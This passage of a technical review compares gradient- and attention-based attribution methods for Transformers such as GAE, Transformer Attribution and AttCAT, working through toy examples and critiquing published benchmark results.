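| Full text, nothing masked | 0.942 | 0.957 |

Discarding negative gradients made a large difference. Multiplying the positive gradients by the attention weight improved the results by only 0.010 and 0.003. In a second test, which masked the top 20% of tokens instead of keeping them, Grad-SAM caused the largest drop on three of four datasets. On AG News, a baseline that uses attention from [CLS] did better, with a drop of 0.177 compared with 0.140 for Grad-SAM.

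Grad-SAM treats position j as input token j in every layer, so it ignores the mixing between tokens that rollout tries to trace.

### Integrating instead of taking one gradient

A gradient at the actual weights can miss a contribution if the output has flattened out there, as a probability close to 1 does. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the attention weights of one layer. They scale all heads of the layer from zero up to their actual weights and average the gradient along the way:

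$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\, dt$$

F is the model's output as a function of the layer's attention matrices $A = [A_1, \dots, A_H]$. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so the scores of all heads in the layer sum to F(A) − F(0). In practice, Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with an average over 20 steps.

For the example's logit, which is linear in the weights, the scores are again 0.2, 0.5 and −0.6. If F is the probability of the positive class, the scores are 0.038, 0.096 and −0.115. They sum to 0.019, the difference between the probability with attention (0.750) and without it (0.731).

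Hao and colleagues found that BERT's separator token received large attention weights but little attribution, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings from vector lengths. They also ranked attention heads by their largest attribution, averaged over 200 examples, and removed the lowest-ranked heads. With 10% of the heads left, BERT labeled about 60% of the sentence pairs in MNLI correctly. When they instead ranked heads by attention times the gradient of the loss, without integration, it labeled about 40% correctly. The two rankings also summarize each head differently, so integration may not explain the whole gap. Hao and colleagues describe the methods as only competitive overall.

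The reference point is harder to defend, because the skip connections still carry each token's features forward when every attention weight in a layer is zero. In the example, y is then 1 rather than 0. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues more generally that a standard Transformer with some attention switched off is not in a neutral state, because other heads and skip paths remain active. A row of weights also never sums to less than 1 when the model runs normally.

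### Transformer Attribution

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and traces the result back through all layers. The method is now usually called Transformer Attribution.

LRP assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and 0 to all others, then passes relevance backward one layer at a time. Each layer divides the relevance of an output among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a learned linear layer with inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, the rule is

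$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

where Transformer Attribution includes only the products $x_j w_{ji}$ that are not negative.

Attention multiplies two computed matrices, the attention map and the values. The rule assigns the output's full relevance to each, so the total doubles. Transformer Attribution rescales the two amounts so that they add up to the original total. The same rescaling keeps relevance from becoming extremely large at skip connections.

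Each attention map $A_l$ now has a matrix of relevance scores, $R_{A_l}$, and a matrix of gradients, $\nabla A_l$. The method multiplies them elementwise, keeps the positive part, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix for the skip connection:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \nabla A_l^h \odot R_{A_l^h} \right)^{+}$$

As in rollout, the final scores come from the [CLS] row of the product over layers, $\bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_1$.

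The one-layer example shows that the product of relevance and gradient is not itself an estimate of a contribution. The attention output supplies 0.1 of the 1.1 in y, so it receives a relevance of 0.091, and half of that goes to the attention map. The individual relevance scores are 0.09 for [CLS], 0.23 for "good" and −0.27 for "dull". Multiplied by the gradients 1, 1 and −2, they become 0.09, 0.23 and 0.55. "Dull" has negative relevance and a negative gradient, so it gets the highest score for the positive class. A model with hundreds of features per token spreads relevance differently, and the example is too small to show how often this happens in practice.

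### GAE

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the relevance scores with the attention map itself. The simpler method became known as GAE:

$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \nabla A_l^h \odot A_l^h \right)^{+}$$

A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, since each token initially holds only its own information. Going from the first layer to the last, every layer updates it:

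$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$$

Multiplying out the updates gives $R = (I + \bar{A}_L) \cdots (I + \bar{A}_1)$. GAE is therefore the same as rollout, except that it replaces each averaged attention matrix with a gradient-weighted map and doesn't divide by 2. Attention weights are never negative, so the product of a weight and its gradient takes the gradient's sign, which removes the problem with "dull".

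In the example, the user now gets different scores for each class. For the positive class, the products are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.6, and taking the positive part leaves "good" at 0.5 and "dull" at 0. For the negative class, the products are −0.2, −0.5 and 0.6, so "good" ends up at 0 and "dull" at 0.6.

GAE is also easier to implement than LRP. It needs only the attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP requires custom code for every layer.

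### The 2021 results

Both papers tested their methods on a base-size ViT with the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 photographs. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of their scores and computed the area under the model's accuracy curve. The first paper also compared the maps with human-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 photographs, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area.

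| Method | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP back to the input | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| LRP, last attention map only | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
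| GAE | 17.32 | 54.61 | not reported |

Transformer Attribution beat rollout on all three measures. Removing the gradient raised the area for highest-first removal from 17.03 to 18.23 (lower is better), which erased about 40% of the lead over rollout on that test. The overlap also fell to 59.88. A version that used only the last layer scored 18.01 on the removal test, still better than rollout over all layers.

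GAE and Transformer Attribution score almost the same, which suggests that relevance scores add little once the gradient is used, and Chefer and colleagues recommend leaving LRP out. Overlap with object outlines is weaker evidence than removal tests, because a model may recognize an animal by its head alone. The first paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether a good explanation should cover the whole object.

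The papers also tested whether the maps depend on the class by explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one. This improved the area under the curve from 17.03 to 16.04 for Transformer Attribution and from 17.32 to 16.72 for GAE. LRP's area hardly changed because its maps look almost the same for every class.

For text, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* explained a BERT model that classifies film reviews and compared the scores with passages that people had marked as reasons for the classification. Transformer Attribution matched the marked words better than the other methods. In one review, BERT's tokenizer split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the method assigned the two pieces to opposite classes. Rollout mostly highlighted the separator token. The benchmark may understate the benefit of separating the classes, because people tended to mark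 complete sentences, which favored a version of LRP that highlighted both positive and negative words.

### Models with two kinds of input

In some models that read an image and a text, or that read an image and output a list of objects, tokens of one kind also take information from tokens of the other kind through cross-attention. The queries come from one set of tokens, s, and the keys and values from another, q, so the attention map isn't square and the update R ← R + ĀR can't be applied to it.

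GAE therefore keeps a separate relevance matrix for each pairing. $R^{ss}$ and $R^{qq}$ start as identity matrices. $R^{sq}$ and $R^{qs}$ start at zero because neither set has seen the other yet. Self-attention among the s tokens mixes whatever they have already absorbed, so it updates both matrices that belong to s:

$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A} R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar{A} R^{sq}$$

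Cross-attention from s to q brings in new information:

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar{R}^{ss})^{\top} \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar{A} R^{qs}$$

The bar over $R^{ss}$ and $R^{qq}$ marks a normalization that subtracts the identity matrix, scales each row of the result to sum to 1 and adds the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own information and the information it gathered from other tokens. The last update accounts for information from s that the q tokens already contain and that now returns to s.

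Chefer and colleagues tested this on DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects. They turned the relevance map of each detected object into a mask and compared it with human outlines in 5,000 photographs. They counted a mask as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5. GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. Transformer Attribution had no rules for cross-attention, so they adapted it by using only the last cross-attention map. The gap between GAE and Transformer Attribution thus mostly measures the value of GAE's new cross-attention rules.

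GAE's lead was smaller on LXMERT, which answers questions about images. Removing the most relevant image regions first gave an area of 51.10 for GAE, 52.75 for Transformer Attribution and 54.17 for raw attention. Accuracy cannot fall to zero in this test because the model can still answer some questions correctly from their text alone.

Other researchers have since used GAE on prostate ultrasound, gene sequences and fake audio recordings. However, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies from 2020 to early 2024 and concluded that cross-attention layers remain hard to interpret and that most evaluations of such explanations are unsystematic.

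### Is it right to multiply the maps across layers?

Rollout multiplies attention matrices because each one describes a single step of mixing. But the gradient in a gradient-weighted map already includes everything that happens between that layer and the output. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, demonstrate this with a linear model of three attention layers and skip connections. They weighted each layer's map, including its skip connection, by the full signed gradient and added up the entries. Each of the three maps summed to 0.0955, exactly the model's output. Since each map alone accounts for the whole output, multiplying them counts the same effects several times.

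The two-layer version of the "good" and "dull" example shows the size of the error. It uses the attention weights from the rollout calculation but adds the skip connection at full strength. After the first layer, the features are 1.1 for [CLS], 0.2 for "good" and −1.6 for "dull", and the logit is y = 0.94. The model is linear, so gradient times input gives the exact contributions.

| Token | Exact contribution | GAE, positive class | GAE, negative class | Same product, signs kept |
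|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| good | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.76 |
| dull | −2.04 | 0 | 1.26 | −1.36 |

For example, the score of "good" for the positive class is 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 1.10 = 0.84. The 0.60 comes from the first layer, and 0.22 and 0.10 are the second layer's products for [CLS] and "good". GAE gives each word's score the correct sign, but the scores don't add up to the logit. In this linear model, the first layer's map with its skip connection would be enough, because its column sums are exactly 1.60, 1.38 and −2.04.

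Real models are not linear, and gradients in their early layers can be noisy. In the ablation of Transformer Attribution, a version that used only a layer near the input scored 27.33 on the highest-first removal test, far worse than the full method. But the method uses only the [CLS] row, and at an early layer much of the information is still in the other rows, so the result doesn't show whether multiplication is necessary.

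### Weighting heads and layers

FocusViT replaces the multiplication with a sum. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, argue that repeated multiplication makes scores vanish and that early layers add mostly noise. They also object to the plain average over heads, which gives a head with almost no influence on the output the same vote as an important one. Each head instead receives a weight according to the total size of its gradients:

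$$w_h = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \left| \nabla A_h(i,j) \right|}{\sum_{h'} \sum_{i,j} \left| \nabla A_{h'}(i,j) \right|}$$

The map of a layer is the weighted sum $\sum_h w_h (A_h \odot \nabla A_h)^{+}$. FocusViT adds up these maps from a starting layer onward. The starting layer is the one that scores best in an insertion or deletion test on validation images.

It is unclear which gradient Ali and colleagues use. Their formulas take the gradient of a loss, but elsewhere they describe it as sensitivity to the class logit. The choice matters because a loss falls when the correct class becomes more likely, so the positive part of its gradient would keep the connections that make that class less likely.

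On five image datasets, FocusViT had the highest faithfulness correlation of six methods. This correlation measures how closely the scores of image regions match the change in the output when those regions are altered. But it was very low for all methods. FocusViT ranged from 0.034 on dog breeds to 0.156 on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects. On flowers it scored 0.035, barely above an LRP method at 0.032. The comparison also leaves out GAE, the method most similar to FocusViT, so we can't tell from it whether weighting heads or skipping layers improves on GAE's simple average and product.

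In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) weight each head by how much gradient reaches its attention and how strongly it concentrates that attention on a few patches. They found that combining the two criteria worked better than using either alone, which suggests that gradient size is not a sufficient guide to a head's importance.

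### What does discarding negative values lose?

Grad-SAM, Transformer Attribution, GAE and FocusViT all set negative values to zero. In a sentiment classifier, "dull" then gets the same score for the positive class as a word with no effect. If the model has only two classes, the user can recover the evidence against one by explaining the other. This is harder with 1,000 classes, because evidence against one class, such as "snail", may not be evidence for any other particular class.

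Clipping can reverse the apparent sign of a word's effect. Suppose a word contributes 0.3 to the logit through one head and −0.9 through another, lowering it by 0.6 overall. GAE sets the −0.9 to zero before averaging over heads, so the word appears to raise the logit slightly.

The main argument for taking the positive part is that it improves results; neither of the 2021 papers derives it from a principle. Barkan and colleagues saw large gains on text, and *DEX-AR* (2026) reports gains for models that generate text about images. On LLaVA, discarding negative gradients raised the maps' overlap with the correct image region from 24.54 to 33.05, but the gains on PaliGemma and Florence-2 were only 0.65 and 2 points. Measuring overlap also favors maps that show only support, since it gives no credit for correctly marking evidence against the output elsewhere in the image.

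Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) argue for keeping the gradient's sign in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. They compared three versions of GAE that weight the attention map by the gradient's positive part, its absolute value or the complete gradient. The absolute value highlighted the same regions for every class. The complete gradient did best on photographs with two kinds of animals. When the class was "zebra", it gave the zebra positive scores and the elephant next to it negative ones, whereas the original GAE often gave some positive score to the wrong animal.

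On photographs of a single object, however, the complete gradient produced maps that were hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues think that all 1,000 classes depend on the same region of such an image, so no single competing class gives the negative scores a clear meaning. They therefore supply a contrasting class, either by attaching a picture of another object to the photograph or by explaining a comparison of two logits, such as $y_1 - y_2$.

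The second option has a mathematical justification that does not depend on their account of attention. Adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so evidence that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction. The gradient of a difference cancels such evidence:

$$\frac{\partial (y_1 - y_2)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} - \frac{\partial y_2}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

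But the scores then explain only why the model ranks class 1 above class 2, and they change with the choice of class 2.

Cui and colleagues examined a photograph of a bald eagle that ImageNet labels "kite", the bird of prey. Their map contrasting "kite" with "bald eagle" showed that the model treated the eagle's white head as a feature of kites. They then searched the training images and found many bald eagles labeled "kite".

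Keeping the sign does not fix the problem with multiplying across layers, and it also allows two negative products to multiply to a positive one. In the two-layer example, "dull" lowers the logit partly through its own position in the first layer. The signed products along this path are −0.12 in the first layer and −0.48 in the second, which multiply to +0.06. The path therefore counts as support for the positive class, even though it lowers the logit.

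Most of the evidence from Cui and colleagues consists of selected heatmaps. Their one large test used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a picture of a zebra attached, and compared the signed version only with GAE. The two methods gave very similar results when the highest-scored patches were removed first. Removing the lowest-scored patches first clearly favored the signed version, because its lowest scores fell on the zebra, and removing the zebra made the original object easier to recognize. This advantage may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the attached zebra provided obvious evidence against the original object for a signed method to detect.

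## How does AttCAT combine features, gradients and attention?

AttCAT, short for Attentive Class Activation Tokens, multiplies each token's features by their gradient, weights the product by attention and adds up the results from all layers. Transformer Attribution and GAE instead start from attention maps and use gradients to weight them. Qiang and colleagues designed AttCAT because attention weights don't reflect the size of the features, and because they thought that earlier methods neglected the skip connection.

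### From features to scores

Qiang and colleagues describe a block as an operation that adds something to what a token already holds:

$$\text{Information}(x_i^{l}) = \text{Information}(x_i^{l-1}) + \text{Interaction}(x_i^{l-1}, x_{\text{others}}^{l-1})$$

The first term comes from the skip connection and the second from attention. Applied over all layers, the equation describes the final features as the original token plus its interactions with other tokens at each layer. The emphasis on the skip connection comes from Lu and colleagues' finding that information in BERT went through skip connections about three times as often as through attention heads. The equation only motivates the method, since no later step computes the two terms separately.

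The next step is to suppose that the logit is a linear function of the last layer's features, $y^c = \sum_i w_i^c \cdot h_i^L$. In that case the coefficients $w_i^c$ are the gradients of the logit. For a real model, the gradients give a linear approximation near the actual features. Multiplying them by the features gives the class activation token, or CAT:

$$\text{CAT}_i^l = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_i^l} \odot h_i^l$$

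This is gradient times input, with the features of layer l as the input. Grad-CAM inspired the method, but CAT keeps a separate gradient for each token instead of averaging over positions. It also keeps negative results instead of setting them to zero, so a word can count against a class.

The product still has one entry per feature component, so each token in BERT-base has 768 numbers. The published formulas don't show how to combine them into one score. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) add them up in *Contrast-CAT*, their extension of the method. Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024) average them in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, where they re-implement CAT and AttCAT for models that predict whether a molecule is toxic. The choice affects only the scale of the scores, so both versions rank the tokens in the same order.

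AttCAT then multiplies by attention, averages over the H heads and adds up the L layers:

$$\text{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, \text{CAT}_i^l$$

CAT has no head index, because the features and their gradients belong to the whole layer. The average over heads therefore applies only to the attention weights, and a head with no influence on the output counts as much as any other.

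### Which attention weight?

An attention weight has two indices, one for the token that receives information and one for the token that supplies it, but the factor $\alpha_i$ has only one. Qiang and colleagues define it as the attention weights of the i-th token, which could mean row i of the attention matrix (what token i receives from each token) or column i (what each token receives from token i).

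Either reading gives a list with one number per token, but the formula needs a single number. The draft that Qiang and colleagues submitted has an elementwise multiplication symbol where the published paper has a dot. An elementwise product doesn't work either, because the attention list has one entry per token, while CAT has one per feature component. The formula of Hartog and colleagues has the same mismatch, and Han and colleagues mention only the "averaged attention" of token i.

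The attention factor could be the average of a column of the attention matrix, which is the average attention a token receives from the whole text. This differs between tokens and fits the factor's stated purpose of capturing a token's importance relative to all the others. The row from [CLS], which contains the attention [CLS] gives each token, would also work. The average of a row would not, because each row sums to 1 and so averages 1/n for every token in a text of n tokens. Attention would then multiply all scores by the same constant, and AttCAT would rank tokens exactly as CAT does when CAT is also summed over layers. Published AttCAT scores should state whether the code uses the column average or the [CLS] row. The example below uses the column average.

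### The two-layer example

In the two-layer version of the "good" and "dull" example, the features after the first layer are 1.1 for [CLS], 0.2 for "good" and −1.6 for "dull". The derivatives of the logit with respect to these features are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and multiplying each feature by its derivative gives the token's CAT score for layer 1. After the second layer, the feature of [CLS] is 0.94, which is also the logit, so its derivative is 1. In both layers, the average attention received is 0.2 for [CLS], 0.43 for "good" and 0.37 for "dull".

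| Token | Exact contribution of the input | CAT, layer 1 | CAT, layer 2 | CAT, both layers | AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1.60 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 2.26 | 0.45 |
| good | 1.38 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| dull | −2.04 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.88 | 0.32 |

AttCAT gets the signs right and ranks "dull" as more influential than "good". Using the [CLS] row instead of the column average would give the same signs and ranking, with scores of 0.05 for "good" and −0.14 for "dull". But "good" would then look almost irrelevant, although it contributes 1.38 to the logit.

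This happens because CAT scores positions rather than words. In the first layer, the position of "good" absorbs so much from "dull" that its feature falls from 1 to 0.2. The word "good" also passes its own information to the other two positions, and CAT credits them for it. Applying gradient times input to the features that enter the first block would give the exact contributions, because each position still represents a single word there. AttCAT's sum starts after the first block, so it omits this step.

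Adding CAT scores across layers also counts the output more than once. Each layer's scores already sum to the whole logit of 0.94, so two layers give twice the logit, and 12 layers of a linear model with no bias terms would give 12 times the logit. Dividing by the number of layers would restore the total but not the individual contributions ("good" would get 0.05 and "dull" −0.24). AttCAT also multiplies by attention, so its scores no longer sum to a fixed multiple of the logit. They can be useful for ranking tokens, but a score of 0.04 doesn't mean that a word added 0.04 to the logit.

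### Why the last layer gives words no score

Both words score exactly zero in layer 2 because the classifier reads only [CLS]. Nothing reads the final features of the other tokens, so changing them cannot change the logit:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_i^L} = 0 \qquad \text{for every token } i \text{ other than [CLS]}$$

The same holds for BERT. In the linear formula that motivated CAT, $\sum_i w_i^c \cdot h_i^L$, only the [CLS] term is nonzero. AttCAT would therefore give every word a score of zero in a single-layer model, such as the original version of the example.

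One layer earlier, a word's features can still reach [CLS], but only through the last attention step. Features in the early layers have many more routes to the classifier. Word scores should therefore shrink toward the end of the network, although the rate depends on the model.

### "I do not like this movie"

Qiang and colleagues show this pattern in a heatmap for the sentence "i do not like this movie", which BERT classifies as negative. The heatmap shows each token's normalized scores in all 12 layers. The table gives grouped sums of these scores for the two most influential words.

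| Layers | not | like |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.33 | −0.28 |
| 3–6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 7–10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 11–12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Published total | 0.72 | −0.37 |

The layer scores for "not" add up to 0.71 rather than 0.72 because of rounding. "Not" supports the negative class and "like" opposes it, as a reader would expect. The first two layers contribute almost half of the score for "not" and three quarters of the score for "like", while the last two layers contribute almost nothing.

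Qiang and colleagues explain the fading scores by citing Abnar and Zuidema's argument that different tokens' features become more alike in deeper layers. That may contribute, but it isn't needed to explain the last layer, where a word's gradient is zero whatever its features contain.

Some of the example's scores are puzzling. "This" gets −0.27 and "movie" −0.14, so two neutral words appear to count against the negative class. The heatmap shows 0.00 for [CLS] in every layer, although the formula would give [CLS] the entire score in the last layer, and the paper doesn't explain why. The published totals of all eight tokens sum to −0.14, which is negative for the class the model chose.

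### Did the rollout comparison include the skip connection?

In another row of the heatmap, labeled "Rollout", every token scores 0.00. Qiang and colleagues use this result to justify summing across layers instead of multiplying. They argue that when layers are multiplied, the tiny scores of the last layers wipe out the larger ones from earlier layers, and they make the same criticism of Transformer Attribution.

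Rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it should not behave like this, because it mixes each layer's matrix with the identity matrix. A layer whose scores are all zero therefore passes the earlier ones on, at most reduced by a constant factor. Rollout also needs a matrix for each layer that shows how much goes from each token to each other token, as *SkipPLUS* (2024), a paper on explaining vision models, points out. But AttCAT produces only one number per token and layer, and Qiang and colleagues don't give the formula for their rollout row.

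The row is almost certainly a plain product of each token's 12 layer scores, without the identity matrix, because the signs of the printed zeros match such a product. A product of nonzero numbers is negative when an odd number of them are negative. The row shows −0.00 for seven tokens, each with an odd number of negative scores, and 0.00 for the separator token, which has none. For example, "not" has one negative score, "do" has three and "like" has nine, counting entries printed as −0.00.

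If we include the identity by multiplying the 12 values of 1 + score for each token and subtracting 1 from the product, "not" gets 0.95 and "like" gets −0.33, close to the 0.72 and −0.37 from summing. The scores in the rollout row vanished because the calculation left out the skip connection. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against Transformer Attribution, which adds the identity matrix at every layer.

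### Does AttCAT account for the skip connection?

AttCAT's formula has no separate term for the skip connection because the gradient with respect to a token's features already covers every later path to the output, including the skip connection. In the example, the skip connection supplies most of the derivative for [CLS]. Methods that take gradients with respect to attention weights have to add an identity matrix because their products omit the skip path.

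A token can influence the output through its skip connection even if no token attends to it, but AttCAT multiplies the token's whole CAT score, including the skip connection's contribution, by the attention it receives. In the example, most of the CAT score of [CLS] comes from the skip connection, but the attention factor of 0.2 cuts that score from 2.26 to 0.45. If [CLS] received no attention, its AttCAT score would be zero.

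Qiang and colleagues introduced the attention factor because they believed that gradients of individual features miss the interaction between tokens. But the gradient at layer l passes through all later attention layers, so it already reflects how token i affects other tokens. The gradient doesn't provide a separate score for each pair of tokens, but neither does AttCAT.

The factor also comes from the wrong layer. The attention weights of layer l determine how tokens use the features from layer l − 1. AttCAT multiplies these weights by the output features of layer l, but the effect of those features on other tokens depends on the attention weights of layer l + 1. In the two-layer example, the [CLS] version scores "good" as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. One factor of 0.5 is the gradient, which comes from attention in the second layer, and the other is attention in the first layer. If a token receives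 heavy attention in consecutive layers, AttCAT counts that attention twice.

*Focused learning by antibody language models using preferential masking of non-templated regions* uses AttCAT rather than attention alone or other attribution methods because AttCAT combines features, gradients and self-attention, which seemed more comprehensive. The derivation doesn't support this reasoning, because the gradient already contains most of what the attention factor is meant to add, so tests are needed to justify including the factor.

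### The BERT results

Qiang and colleagues tested AttCAT on BERT with deletion tests on six datasets. SST-2, Amazon, Yelp and IMDB consist of reviews. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. They used 2,000 random examples for Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, and the full test sets for the others. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability (AOPC, higher is better) and, in parentheses, the log-odds score (lower is better).

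| Dataset | Rollout | Transformer Attribution | CAT | AttCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.286 (−0.641) | 0.354 (−1.038) | 0.352 (−1.115) | 0.371 (−1.319) |
| IMDB | 0.331 (−1.323) | 0.421 (−2.137) | 0.406 (−3.052) | 0.528 (−3.671) |
| Yelp | 0.277 (−1.055) | 0.434 (−2.508) | 0.421 (−2.587) | 0.473 (−3.169) |
| Amazon | 0.324 (−1.303) | 0.415 (−1.889) | 0.409 (−2.157) | 0.457 (−2.332) |
| MNLI | 0.151 (0.321) | 0.130 (0.214) | 0.157 (0.121) | 0.164 (0.008) |
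| QQP | 0.139 (0.262) | 0.145 (0.114) | 0.134 (0.121) | 0.139 (0.073) |

AttCAT had the best score in every cell except AOPC on QQP, where it scored 0.139, below Transformer Attribution and even raw attention (0.143). Its lead over Transformer Attribution was small on SST-2 (0.371 compared with 0.354) and large on IMDB (0.528 compared with 0.421).

The ablation supports the attention factor more strongly than the derivation does. CAT, which omits attention, had a lower AOPC than Transformer Attribution on every dataset except MNLI. Adding attention raised the AOPC by 0.122 on IMDB, about 0.05 on Yelp and Amazon, and less than 0.02 on SST-2. AttCAT inherits any distortion in the gradients, so attention could improve the ranking even though it is hard to justify in theory. Perhaps it suppresses tokens whose gradients are large but noisy.

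The comparison didn't include GAE, although Chefer and colleagues had published it the year before.

### An independent retest

In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested AttCAT and GAE on BERT as baselines for their own method, which restricts relevance propagation to attention heads that follow grammatical relations or fixed relative positions. The table compares the AOPC values from Song, Cui and colleagues with those from Qiang and colleagues.

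| Dataset | AttCAT, original test | AttCAT, retest | GAE, retest | Raw attention, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.423 | 0.374 |
| IMDB | 0.528 | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.354 |
| Yelp | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.404 | 0.376 |
| MNLI | 0.164 | 0.138 | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| QQP | 0.139 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

GAE beat AttCAT on four datasets and tied with it on QQP. On IMDB, where AttCAT had its largest success in the original test, it now did worse than raw attention. But AttCAT had the best log-odds score of all methods on Yelp, at −2.034, compared with −1.898 for the new method.

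The absolute values are not directly comparable because Song and colleagues masked tokens for both measures, while Qiang and colleagues deleted them for AOPC. The two groups may also have used different fine-tuned versions of BERT. But neither difference should matter much if AttCAT were clearly better. The original IMDB result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

On QQP, Song and colleagues used only pairs of duplicate questions, which probably explains the jump from 0.139 to 0.447. Removing words from one of two duplicates easily makes them differ. Unrelated questions rarely match after words are removed, so even a perfect ranking can't lower the probability much in a test that includes many unrelated pairs. AttCAT's loss on QQP in the original test is therefore weak evidence against it. In the retest, AttCAT, GAE and raw attention all score 0.447 on QQP, so that result doesn't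 favor any of them.

A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in AOPC is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind a method is correct. In one control experiment, Song and colleagues chose the attention heads at random, instead of by their function, and still got an AOPC of 0.432 on SST-2, which is only 0.006 below the full method and above GAE.

### Question answering

Both groups also tested question answering on SQuAD, where the answer is a passage of the given text. Qiang and colleagues counted how many tokens of the correct answer were among the 20 highest-scored. For BERT on the second version of SQuAD, an average of 1.65 answer tokens out of a possible 3.84 were in AttCAT's top 20, compared with 1.27 for raw attention and 0.48 for rollout.

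In the retest, AttCAT beat raw attention in only three of six combinations of model and dataset. With BERT, it lost on the first version of SQuAD (31.4% to raw attention's 36.3%) but won on the second (18.8% to 4.7%). With GPT-2, it lost on both versions (17.5% to 29.0% and 17.0% to 27.9%).

This measure gives a method credit for finding the answer rather than the words that influenced the model. A question-answering BERT computes a start score and an end score for each token from that token's final features, so the last-layer gradient of a token's start score is zero at every other token. When the model answers correctly, the token it selects as the start is part of the answer, so CAT gives the answer a score directly. A method gets no credit for finding words in the question, which tell the model what to look for, however much they matter.

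### Do different classes get different scores?

Qiang and colleagues also checked whether the explanation changes with the class. They ranked the tokens once for the predicted class and once for the remaining classes, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical. They interpret a lower value as a more "confident" explanation.

| Dataset | Transformer Attribution | CAT | AttCAT |
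|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.336 | 0.101 | 0.018 |
| IMDB | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| Yelp | 0.121 | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Amazon | 0.152 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| MNLI | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.017 |
| QQP | 0.222 | 0.373 | 0.349 |

AttCAT's rankings for different classes clearly differ, with similarity scores close to zero on every dataset except QQP. The rankings from a version of LRP that uses only the last layer were much more similar across classes, scoring between 0.858 and 0.965.

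However, a τ near zero is not obviously ideal. If a model has two classes whose logits are exact opposites, as in the "good" and "dull" example, a signed method should completely reverse the order of the tokens, giving a τ of −1. A method that assigned random scores to each class would also have a τ near zero.

The values are even harder to interpret because the published formula compares lists of token numbers rather than ranks. Suppose the tokens are ordered 2, 1, 3 for one class and in exact reverse, 3, 1, 2, for the other. Their ranks have a τ of −1, but the two lists have a τ of 1/3. For long texts, the lists for exactly opposite orders would typically have a τ near zero. If the code follows the formula, AttCAT's values could reflect either exactly opposite orders or unrelated ones.

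### Contrast-CAT

Han and colleagues started from another weakness. In the review "It is very slow.", which BERT classified as negative, AttCAT failed to mark "slow" as important. They blame features that have nothing to do with the class but still enter the product of gradient and features. Contrast-CAT therefore subtracts the features of a reference text that the model does not assign to the class:

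$$I_R(x)_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{\alpha}_i^l \sum_{k} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_{i,k}^l} \left( h_{i,k}^l - r_{i,k}^l \right)$$

Here k indexes the feature components, $\hat{\alpha}_i^l$ is the averaged attention, and $r_i^l$ is the feature vector at the same position in the reference text. Reference texts come from the training data and must have a model score below 0.001 for the explained class.

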